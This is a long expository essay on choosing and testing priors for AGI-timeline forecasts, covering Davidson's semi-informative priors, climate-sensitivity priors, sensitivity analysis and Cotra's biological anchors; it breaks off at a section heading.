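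Critics call the danger in such estimates the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver argued that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at most a 50% chance at each, and so had at most a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance.

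Arbital identifies several errors that tend to go together. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned from seeing the earlier stages succeed. They overlook ways to skip a stage, and they prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

Comparison with the version that has a single unknown p makes the failure to learn clear. If Trump has the same chance p of passing each of the six stages, and p has a flat prior, his probability of passing all six is 1/7, or 14%. Once he has passed four, his probability of passing the remaining two is 5/7, or 71%, which is close to the markets' estimate.

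Carlsmith anticipated the objection. He made each premise conditional on the earlier ones, and replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. When he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to make the versions agree. He also acknowledged that a catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that.

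The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put 85%, 95% and 95% on the same three premises, which gives 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because he suspected he was committing the multiple stage fallacy. But he and Carlsmith were by then using the same number of stages, so the gap between 5% and 77% comes from their different beliefs about AI. Their disagreement over the third premise, that misaligned systems would disempower humanity, accounts for almost a factor of five in that gap.

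Listing the routes to an outcome, instead of the steps it requires, creates the opposite bias and makes the outcome look too likely. Someone who thinks of ten ways for AI to cause a disaster and gives each a moderate probability will find disaster nearly certain, and someone who lists everything that has to go right will find safety nearly impossible. A forecaster can check for both biases by building the argument each way and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

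### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists argued for more than a decade about a similar prior. Climate sensitivity, S, is the long-run warming that follows from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In the simplest model,

S = F/λ

where F is the extra heat trapped by the doubling, about 3.7 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat that the Earth gives off for each degree of warming. Observations bear more directly on λ. If λ is close to zero, S is enormous, so even a small chance of a very low λ has alarming consequences.

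Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that estimates of S depended heavily on the investigators' prior assumptions as well as on the observations. They proposed choosing the prior to suit the forecast's purpose, so a forecast of S itself would use a prior flat in S. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, traces the work to a 2004 workshop of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and disputes the use of that prior in the panel's next report.

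In *comment on frame et al* (2006), the climate scientist James Annan praised the demonstration that natural-looking descriptions of ignorance lead to markedly different results. But in a 2011 paper (abstract quoted in Curry 2011, *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*), Annan and Julia Hargreaves rejected the flat prior on S. Most of the recent estimates had given more than a 5% chance to a sensitivity above 6 °C. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit was close to 4 °C.

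A prior predictive check shows why they object. A flat prior on S from 0.5 to 20 °C gives a 72% chance that S is above 6 °C before anyone looks at the data. One reader of *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, asked whether anyone believed beforehand that values from 10 to 20 °C were plausible.

But a flat prior on λ over the same range fails in the opposite direction, because it gives a 51% chance that S is below 1 °C. The table shows how both priors update on invented measurements. The first measurement puts λ at 1.2, with a standard error of 0.4. Three more of the same quality reduce the standard error to 0.2 and leave the estimate unchanged.

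| Prior, with S between 0.5 and 20 °C | S above 6 °C, before data | After one measurement | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in S | 72% | 34% | 0.8% |
| Flat in λ | 6% | 7% | 0.2% |

After one measurement, the choice of prior strongly affects the answers to a policymaker's questions. So does the forecaster's choice of where to cut off the range. With a flat prior on S, lowering the upper limit from 20 °C to 10 °C reduces the result from 34% to 22%.

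Lewis preferred a Jeffreys prior. When an instrument measures λ with a constant error, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior flat in λ. In a 2013 reanalysis of an earlier study, Lewis reduced the 90% range for S from 2.1–8.9 °C to 2.0–3.6 °C, mainly by changing the statistical method. The result depends on a rule that can give different priors for different instruments, even when they measure the same climate. A rule that removes an implausible upper tail can also remove a real risk, and this one does so by favouring low sensitivities that many climate scientists would reject on physical grounds.

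The dispute narrowed mostly because the evidence improved. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) combined the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and the record of past climates. Its main calculation, with a prior flat in λ, gave a 95th percentile for S of 4.7 °C, and a prior flat in S raised it to 5.7 °C. The next IPCC assessment, in 2021, gave 2 to 5 °C as the very likely range.

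The choice of prior still moves the upper tail by a full degree, which is a lot for anyone planning for the worst case. But it no longer determines whether a sensitivity above 6 °C is a serious possibility or a remote one, because climate scientists had several independent ways to measure the same quantity. Forecasters of AI have no such set of measurements for the yearly chance of AGI or the ceiling on software efficiency, so they should not expect a dispute about those priors to fade in the same way.

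### Whether the check is circular

Forecasters are supposed to choose a prior before they make the forecast. Someone who changes the prior because the forecast looks wrong seems to be choosing the answer first and then picking assumptions to fit it.

A prior predictive check uses simulated data, so the forecaster does not use the real data twice. According to *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021), the procedure is not cheating as long as analysts rely on their knowledge of the field and not on the data they are about to analyse. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) goes further and treats the prior as a model assumption that analysts can test like any other and that need not express anyone's personal belief.

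Given the model, a prior and the forecast it implies are the same belief described in two ways, so accepting one and rejecting the other is inconsistent. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit, with neither automatically taking priority. A forecaster who finds 3% too low for a five-step catastrophe can raise the probabilities of the steps, accept that the steps are connected, or decide on reflection that 3% is right.

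These replies work better for epidemics than for AGI. Doctors know from other outbreaks how long people take to recover, but forecasters have no earlier case of AGI to learn from. If a forecaster keeps adjusting the prior until the chance of AGI by 2036 looks right, the model's output is just the opinion the forecaster started with. Intuitions about what is absurd can also be wrong. In late 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up in AI progress that had been very unlikely under their own forecasts months earlier.

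A forecaster can reduce the danger by checking the prior against outcomes that people can judge without settling the question in dispute. For example, people with very different views on AGI can agree on whether a prior gives sensible forecasts for 1956 or for the pace of progress over the last five years. It also helps to write down the acceptable range for each outcome before running the model, and to publish the forecast from the original prior next to the revised one so that readers can see how much of the final number came from the revision.

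### Weakly informative priors

Weakly informative priors include some of this knowledge from the start. They reflect facts that hold for a whole class of problems but leave out most of what is known about the particular case.

A change of 5 in log-odds moves a probability from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%, and single inputs rarely have effects that large. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) therefore puts all the inputs on a common scale and gives each effect a Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5. The Cauchy is a bell-shaped distribution with very long tails, and at this scale it leaves a 30% chance of an effect larger than 5 in either direction, so strong evidence can still overcome the prior. In tests on a collection of real datasets, this prior predicted better than the alternatives it was compared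 with.

The default is not safe to copy into a forecast that has no data. For the constant term, which sets the probability for an average case, it uses a wider Cauchy prior with a scale of 10. That prior puts 73% of its weight on probabilities below 1% or above 99%, which is worse than the 65% in the log-odds example. This does little harm in a regression with plenty of data, because the data soon determine the constant term. A forecaster of a software intelligence explosion has no such data, so the forecast would keep the 73% weight on extreme probabilities.

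A better approach is to start from the outcome. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the probability of an explosion is below 1% or above 99%. A normal prior on the log-odds, centred on 0, then needs a standard deviation of 2.3, and it puts 65% of its weight on probabilities between 10% and 90%. The 5% and the centre at even odds are both opinions, but anyone can understand them and argue for different ones.

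Wang and colleagues developed a way to check what priors imply about outcomes in models too complicated to solve by hand. An expert names some hypothetical results that would be surprising and some that would not, and a computer searches for priors that match those judgments. There may be no match among priors of the chosen type, in which case either the type of prior or the expert's judgments must change. More often, many priors match. Planners should know this because priors that pass the same check may still give different forecasts of how soon AGI will arrive.

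## Replacing ignorance with reference classes

A forecaster can also take a prior from history. Reference-class forecasting means finding past cases that resemble the present one, working out how often or how quickly they succeeded, and starting from that base rate. For example, someone planning a new kitchen might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took before looking at the builder's schedule. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this the "outside view", because it sets aside the details of the case.

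Davidson's 2021 report is the fullest attempt to do this for AGI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI research and whether AGI had arrived. He calls a reasonable forecast for this person a "semi-informative" prior. It belongs to the same family of distributions as Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior, but its first-trial probability comes from reference classes instead of being set at one half.

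### Four reference classes

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the chance of success within the first n years is

P(success within n years) = n/(N − 1 + n)

A base rate for any period therefore determines N. If a quarter of comparable projects succeed within 20 years, N is 61. Davidson used four reference classes to set or limit the first-trial probability for AGI.

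| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a conservative estimate, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two, by assumption, in all of history | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
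| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed within ten years | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in N, the median time to success is N − 1 years. The median of 75 years in the first class would therefore imply a first-trial probability of 1 in 76. The conservative estimate is lower, at 1 in 300, because the list contains only successes and omits an unknown number of ambitious projects that failed. At 1 in 300, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a century of the start of research.

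The second and third classes only give upper bounds on the probability of AGI. AGI cannot be more likely in a given year than all transformative developments combined. And if the method gave every ambitious technology a high chance, it would predict far more breakthroughs than almost anyone expects. The data on conjectures, which the research group AI Impacts collected, are the best of the four, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

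Davidson combined the classes by judgement into a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. He considers all four arguments fairly weak, and thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. The lower part of the range is based more on caution than on data. None of the point estimates in the table is below 1 in 300, and the main support for a lower value is a stricter version of the third class, in which he expects fewer than 0.25 of the ten technologies to arrive within a decade.

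With 1 in 300, one virtual success and 64 years of failure, the chance of another 16 years without AGI is

(299 + 64)/(299 + 64 + 16) = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The failures have little influence on this result. They lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and without them the 16-year forecast would have been 5.1%. The ends of the range, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, give 1.5% and 9%.

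### Counting researchers and computing power

A forecast that counts calendar years treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, like 2020, when many did. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years so far. This follows from a standard economic model in which the level of technology, A, grows with the number of researchers, L:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

The constant δ sets the overall pace, and φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is below 1, as evidence from other fields suggests, A is proportional to total research raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in total research then raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes that each 1% increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

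He assumed a chance of 1 in 300 a year for a field growing at a typical 4.3%, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI research, measured by published papers, had been growing at about 11%. The number of 1% steps in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, so each year of AI research counts as ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or about 2.5, typical years. That makes 159 typical years by 2020 and 40 more by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

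Counting effort also helps answer the objection that people have tried to automate work since ancient times. If the trials began in 5000 BC and each year counted equally, the 4.2% forecast would fall to 0.2%. But technology progressed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the forecast was 3.1%.

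The version based on computing power defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation used to develop a single AI system. To compare computation with research, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings, while the amount of AI research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equal to five doublings of computation.

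Computation doubled about 59 times between what one dollar bought in 1956 and what was used to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020, which is equivalent to 193 typical years of research. Falling prices and rising budgets would add the equivalent of 37 more years by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 69 if it cost $100 billion. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7% in the first case and 12% in the second.

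Davidson added three versions that use comparisons with biology. One gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, which he puts at 10^24 operations. Another gives even odds by 10^41 operations, an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, and rules out AGI below 10^21. The third spreads most of its probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41. Averaging all the versions based on computing power gives 15%, or 13% after he allows for fewer virtual successes.

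### From 4% to 8%

With equal weights, the three definitions of a trial give (4% + 8% + 13%)/3, or about 8%. Davidson then refined the average by updating the weights. A version that implied a high probability of AGI by 2020 should lose weight, because AGI did not arrive. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The probability of 64 years of failure is 61% under the first and 94% under the second, so their weights become 39% and 61%.

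Keeping the weights fixed would lead to a contradiction. Suppose that a button either makes a sound half the time or never does, and that both possibilities are equally likely. Someone who never updates gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But the chance that the button can make a sound at all is only 50%.

The final central estimate starts with a 30% weight on each definition of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. After the update, the probability of AGI is 7.5% by 2036, which Davidson rounds to 8%, and 20% by 2100. The low estimate for 2036, 1%, combines a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 with a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and leaves out computing power. The high estimate, 18%, combines a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 with rapid growth in research and spending, and mostly leaves out failures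 before 2000. Davidson calls both estimates quite extreme, because each combines several independent assumptions that all push it in the same direction.

### Which cases are similar enough

Any event belongs to many classes, which usually have different base rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the reference class problem, and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice is little help with AGI, because the narrowest class, earlier inventions of AGI, is empty, and the class with the best statistics, mathematical conjectures, is the one Davidson finds least relevant. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon.

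The philosopher Alan Hájek, who reviewed Davidson's report with Jeremy Strasser, has argued that the reference class problem affects every main interpretation of probability. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, still have to decide which past cases should guide that belief. In this example, the problem arises even within one class. The first class's optimistic estimate, 1 in 50, gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and its lower bound gives 0.5%.

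Hájek and Strasser also showed Davidson how the choice of classes affects the number of virtual successes. A single closely matching class, with members of similar difficulty, would justify a firm prior with many virtual successes, while several loosely related classes would justify fewer. In this model, though, a less firm prior also lowers the forecast, because the forecaster learns more from the failures. With half a virtual success, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 3.6%.

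In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objects that a base rate requires sufficiently similar cases. A scene set in 1988 concerns the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers would by then match his estimate of the brain's computing power. When a character named Humbali calls this a base rate, Yudkowsky answers that engineers and evolution use computation too differently for one to be informative about the other. He adds that nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, although the brain runs on about that much power.

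The scene's objection to Moravec's estimate applies equally to Davidson's versions based on a human lifetime and on evolution. He calls the biological hypotheses highly speculative, yet gives these two versions a quarter of the initial weight in his central estimate. Moving that weight to the version that compares computing power with research lowers the estimate from 7.5% to about 6%, so his framework can do without the biological comparisons. But the objection also partly applies to the historical classes, since AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that affect how long it takes to develop.

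In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) lists many things people call an outside view, such as extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd or distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and thinks the other methods benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. He names Davidson's four classes as a proper use. But he accepts Yudkowsky's point that a reference class needs a large sample and an especially close match, and calls weaker comparisons analogies. By that standard, a class with 11 members and another with two look more like analogies.

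*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly argues that forecasts of catastrophe based on past cases are unreliable because no suitable reference class exists. It objects to using such forecasts in public policy, but not to forecasting as an academic activity.

Davidson answers that several weak arguments, each from a different reference class, can together narrow the range of reasonable values. This seems right about the extremes. The history of technology gives good reason to reject the 50% first-trial probability of Laplace's rule, and some reason to reject 1 in a million. But it gives little help in choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which produce forecasts for 2036 that differ by a factor of six. Davidson proposed a test that could help, which is to collect what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and see how well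 the method would have predicted it.

### Objections to the model

In the basic model, AGI is more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, which is absurd for a project that needs many steps. Davidson responds with models in which researchers must complete multiple independent tasks. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, so the probability these models remove from the early years moves to later ones. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred.

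These models assume only that at least one task was unfinished in 2020. Someone who is sure that several remain gets a much lower probability of AGI. Even with the generous first-trial probability of one half, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.8% if three independent tasks each remain unfinished after 64 years of effort. As in the example of a catastrophe with five steps, the low figure is mostly due to the assumption of independence.

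Another worry is that the method would give a fair chance to anything, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different, because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people have been failing to find it for much longer, and it is more likely to be impossible. This is a reasonable defence, but it confirms that the forecast comes from judgements about the inputs. He also admits that these judgements might not change if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet.

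The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens with a complaint about papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that readers have to dig for them. Hájek and Strasser objected to giving a result to a decimal place when the inputs are so vague and subjective. Davidson writes that only the first significant figure means anything, and provides an online tool where readers can enter their own assumptions. The tool makes the subjective choices easier to see, but readers still have to decide which ones to make.

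Some readers still preferred Laplace's rule. They argued that the founders of AI were optimists, so a high first-trial probability may not have looked foolish in 1956, and that the length of a trial now hardly affects the forecast. Davidson answered that such a large advance after so little effort would be very rare, perhaps unprecedented, and that the length of a trial stops mattering only after Laplace's rule implies that AGI should already exist. But he granted that the early optimism is some evidence for a higher probability. He also granted that knowing about the decades of failure might have made his own range too low, which is a problem for anyone who tries to reconstruct a prior from 1956.

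### The forecast in late 2026

If AGI does not arrive in the last weeks of 2026, the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives the following chance for the ten years from 2027 to 2036:

1 − (299 + 70)/(299 + 70 + 10) = 1 − 369/379 = 2.6%

At the start of 2021, the same version gave 2.7% for the next ten years. Between the two forecasts, AI went from GPT-3 to a score of 94% on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark Todd cites. The model can't take this progress into account, so its forecast changed only because six more years passed without AGI. With first-trial probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the figures for 2027 to 2036 are 0.9% and 5.6%. Counting researcher-years raises the central figure to 5%, if the field has kept growing at 11% a year.

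Current forecasts give far higher probabilities. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI implies a chance of a little under one half by the end of 2036. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Some laboratory leaders in the review by Sarma and colleagues expected AGI within one to four years. Even the survey of AI researchers in that review has a median of 2047, centuries earlier than the calendar-year model's median, which is now about 2395. These forecasts define their milestones differently, but this cannot explain a gap of this size.

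An earlier Epoch AI review of forecasting models had already shown this gap. Models that take an outside view gave later dates than models of how AI develops, one of which, based on biological comparisons, had a median of 2052. Epoch AI's team rated Davidson's model the best of the outside-view models.

None of this refutes the prior as a view from 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, someone at the Dartmouth conference would have given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so its arrival by then would be only mildly surprising. The successful technologies in Davidson's list took a median of 75 years, which, counted from 1956, gives 2031. This is partly a coincidence, and the list leaves out failures. Still, it shows that the history of technology is compatible with early AGI, and that much of the central forecast's lateness comes from allowing for projects that never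 succeeded.

### Updating on direct evidence

In 2021 Davidson thought direct evidence would mostly lower the near-term forecast. He noted that AI was not close to matching people at writing a novel, running a company or conducting scientific research. A simple way to allow for this was to assume that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, which lowered his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

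Ruling out early years can only lower the chance of AGI by a fixed date. A forecaster who thinks that AI has come close to AGI needs the full form of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | AGI by 2036) / P(evidence | no AGI by 2036)

A chance of 2.6% means odds of about 1 to 37. To reach even odds, the state of AI in late 2026 would have to be 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. This is less demanding than it sounds, because 81% of the probability that the model gives to "no AGI by 2036" is for cases where AGI is more than a century away, and today's AI would be very surprising in most of those.

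The table shows the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036, assuming that the evidence only rules out waits above a certain length.

| Longest wait the evidence allows | First-trial probability 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 100 years | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| 30 years | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| 20 years | 53% | 51% | 50% |

The choice of first-trial probability changes the forecast by a factor of six if there is no limit on the wait for AGI, but it hardly matters if the limit is 30 years. The forecaster might as well spread the probability evenly over those 30 years. Davidson recommends a uniform or log-uniform distribution in such cases, because his framework is a poor fit when there is a date by which AGI is very likely. The important judgement is then how long the wait could still be, which his reference classes do not cover.

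A reference-class prior is most useful where direct evidence is scarce. Davidson would not use one where people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip, or to predict an event such as a large settlement on Mars, which would have clear early signs. A reference-class prior is a much better starting point than Laplace's rule for a technology at the stage AI had reached in 1956, with a serious research effort and no reliable measure of progress.

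The reference-class estimate can also serve as a fallback for forecasters who doubt their reading of the evidence. Suppose the direct evidence suggests a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that this reading is badly wrong. Giving the reference-class estimate of 2.6% a weight of 20% lowers the forecast to about 41%. The log-uniform fallback from 1 to 100 years has a median of ten years, so it would leave the forecast at 50%. The reference-class fallback makes sense if the forecaster worries that current AI is no guide to how far away AGI is. If the forecaster worries only that progress may be slower than it looks, 2.6% is too low, because they still believe that AI has covered much of the distance.

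## Testing how much a forecast depends on its priors

Even when a prior comes from a formal rule or from history, a forecaster needs to know how much the forecast depends on it. Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's assumptions and recording how much its conclusions change. The easiest version changes one input at a time and takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. With more effort, a forecaster can vary all the inputs together, change the shape of a prior, or calculate the highest and lowest forecasts that a class of priors allows.

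### Changing one input at a time

Davidson tested the forecast chance of AGI by 2036 in this way. He started from Laplace's rule, which gives 20%, and changed the model's four inputs one at a time. The third column of the table shows his results. The last column shows the results from a more sensible baseline, which has a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and gives a forecast of 4.2%.

| Input | Values tried | From Laplace's rule | From 1 in 300 |
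|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual successes | 0.5 and 1 | 0.11 to 0.20 | 0.036 to 0.042 |
| Start date | 1800, 1956 and 2000 | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.030 to 0.048 |
| Definition of a trial | Time, research or computing power | 0.14 to 0.71 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| First-trial probability | 1/2 to 1/10,000 (last column: 1/100 to 1/1,000) | 0.001 to 0.20 | 0.015 to 0.089 |

Davidson warned that his values were "not trustworthy", because a first-trial probability of one half is much too high. The formula shows why this distorts the other rows. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N, n failures so far and m trials to come, the chance of success is

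m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 cuts the number of failures from 220 to 20. If N is 2, the forecast rises about sixfold, because failures make up most of the denominator. If N is 300, failures matter much less, and the forecast rises only from 3.0% to 4.8%.

The test was still useful, because it showed that only the first-trial probability could make the forecast extremely low, and Davidson then studied that input in the most detail. But it greatly exaggerated the importance of the start date and the virtual successes. A one-at-a-time test measures each input's effect near one baseline, and hardly anyone would defend the baseline used here.

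Even with a better baseline, the method never changes two inputs at once, so it misses interactions between them. Starting from 4.2%, a start date of 2000 adds 0.6 percentage points and a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.7. Adding both effects to the starting forecast gives 9.5%, but changing both inputs together gives 12%. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If ten inputs can each vary between 0 and 1, one-at-a-time tests that start from the middle stay within a ball that fills only 0.25% of the space of possible combinations.

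### Varying all the inputs together

The alternative is to draw every input from its prior at the same time, run the model thousands of times, and work out how much of the variation in the results comes from each input. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

S = variance of the average outcome given the input / total variance of the outcome

To calculate an input's index, the forecaster fixes that input at a value, averages the outcome over all the others, and measures how much the average changes as the fixed value changes. An input with an index of 0.6 accounts for 60% of the variance in the outcome on its own. If the inputs are independent, any variance that they don't account for individually comes from interactions between them.

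In the invented example, AI must improve by 1 to 10 orders of magnitude before AGI arrives, and it improves by 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude a year, with flat priors on both quantities. If the outcome counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its variance divides up as follows.

| Outcome | Size of the gap | Speed | The two in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within three years | 61% | 10% | 29% |
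| AGI after more than ten years | 14% | 31% | 55% |

The gap matters more for early arrival, while speed matters more for late arrival, so a forecaster has to repeat the analysis for each outcome that a planner cares about. The share for combinations is large because speed affects early arrival only when the gap is fairly small. If the gap is 8 orders of magnitude, no speed in the range brings AGI within three years.

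An input's total index also counts the combinations in which it takes part. For early arrival, the total index is 90% for the gap and 39% for speed. A forecaster can safely fix an input at a single value if its total index is close to zero. This guarantee is stronger than that of a one-at-a-time test, but it holds only for the priors the forecaster used.

### Changing the shape of a prior

For the returns to software research, r, the chance of acceleration ranged from 33% to 81% depending on the scale on which the prior was flat. A forecaster who accepts the log scale but thinks values near the median of 1.2 are the most likely might replace the flat prior with a triangular one, which peaks at the median and falls in straight lines to zero at 0.4 and 3.6.

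This change in the prior's shape raises the chance that r is above 1 from 58% to 65%, but cuts the chance that it is above 2 from 27% to 14%. Testing only whether progress accelerates would show little effect and miss the roughly halved risk of a long acceleration.

### Bounds over a whole class of priors

However many priors a forecaster tries, someone can propose another. Robust Bayesian analysis deals with this by calculating the highest and lowest probabilities that any prior in a stated class can give. A common class is called epsilon-contamination. The forecaster keeps most of the weight on the original prior, π₀, and allows a share ε to go to any distribution q at all:

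π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

If an event's original probability is P₀, its probability before any data ranges from (1 − ε)P₀, when q assigns it probability 0, to (1 − ε)P₀ + ε, when q assigns it probability 1.

The range for r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a 58% chance of acceleration. If 20% of the weight can go to any other prior, the chance could be anywhere from 47% to 67%. It could fall below 50% if that share exceeds 14%, and below one in three if the share exceeds 43%. These thresholds are often more useful than the bounds, because nobody has a strong reason for choosing 20%, but readers can judge whether they trust a prior enough to give it 86% of the weight.

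Data can narrow the bounds, because the forecaster then has to update q as well:

P(event | data) = [(1 − ε)P₀(event and data) + εq(event and data)] / [(1 − ε)P₀(data) + εq(data)]

In Davidson's calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research is 5.1%. If 20% of the weight can go to any prior on the yearly chance, the forecast can range from 4% to 24%. After 64 years without AGI, the forecast for the next 16 years is 4.2%, with a range of 3.2% to 6.0%. The upper bound drops sharply because 64 years without AGI would be very unlikely under a prior that favours a high yearly chance.

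The forecast's apparent robustness depends on an assumption shared by every prior in the class, that the yearly chance is constant. If q can instead be any distribution of arrival dates, it can put all its probability on the years from 2021 to 2036. Such a q predicts the 64 failures perfectly, and the upper bound rises to 27%. The record of failure is therefore little evidence against the view that AGI was always going to take about 70 years.

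Bounds of this kind tend to be too wide, because the class includes priors that nobody holds. If the class also covers the priors that people actually disagree about, narrow bounds are good evidence that the forecast depends little on its prior, while wide bounds are only weak evidence that it depends a lot.

### Cotra's forecast from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them. Enough time has passed to compare how the forecast changed with its inputs against what has happened since.

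As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods. She used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network about as powerful as the human brain and differ in the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved its performance.

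| Anchor | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
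| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

Cotra used a log-uniform prior within each band of horizon lengths. The bands together cover nine orders of magnitude, and she weighted them by judgement.

The second part of the model estimates when that much computation becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. She also limited how far each trend could go. The model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

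When Cotra announced her report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that many inputs "aren't pinned down well", and she released the model as code. She named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra's warnings in the report that she thought her forecast of hardware prices was the most likely to be "knowably mistaken" and that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

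In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said that the model's estimate of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She therefore expected errors from outside the model to be smaller than the uncertainty within it. All of that width was in one part of the model, although her inference from it was a natural one.

### Which input was wrong

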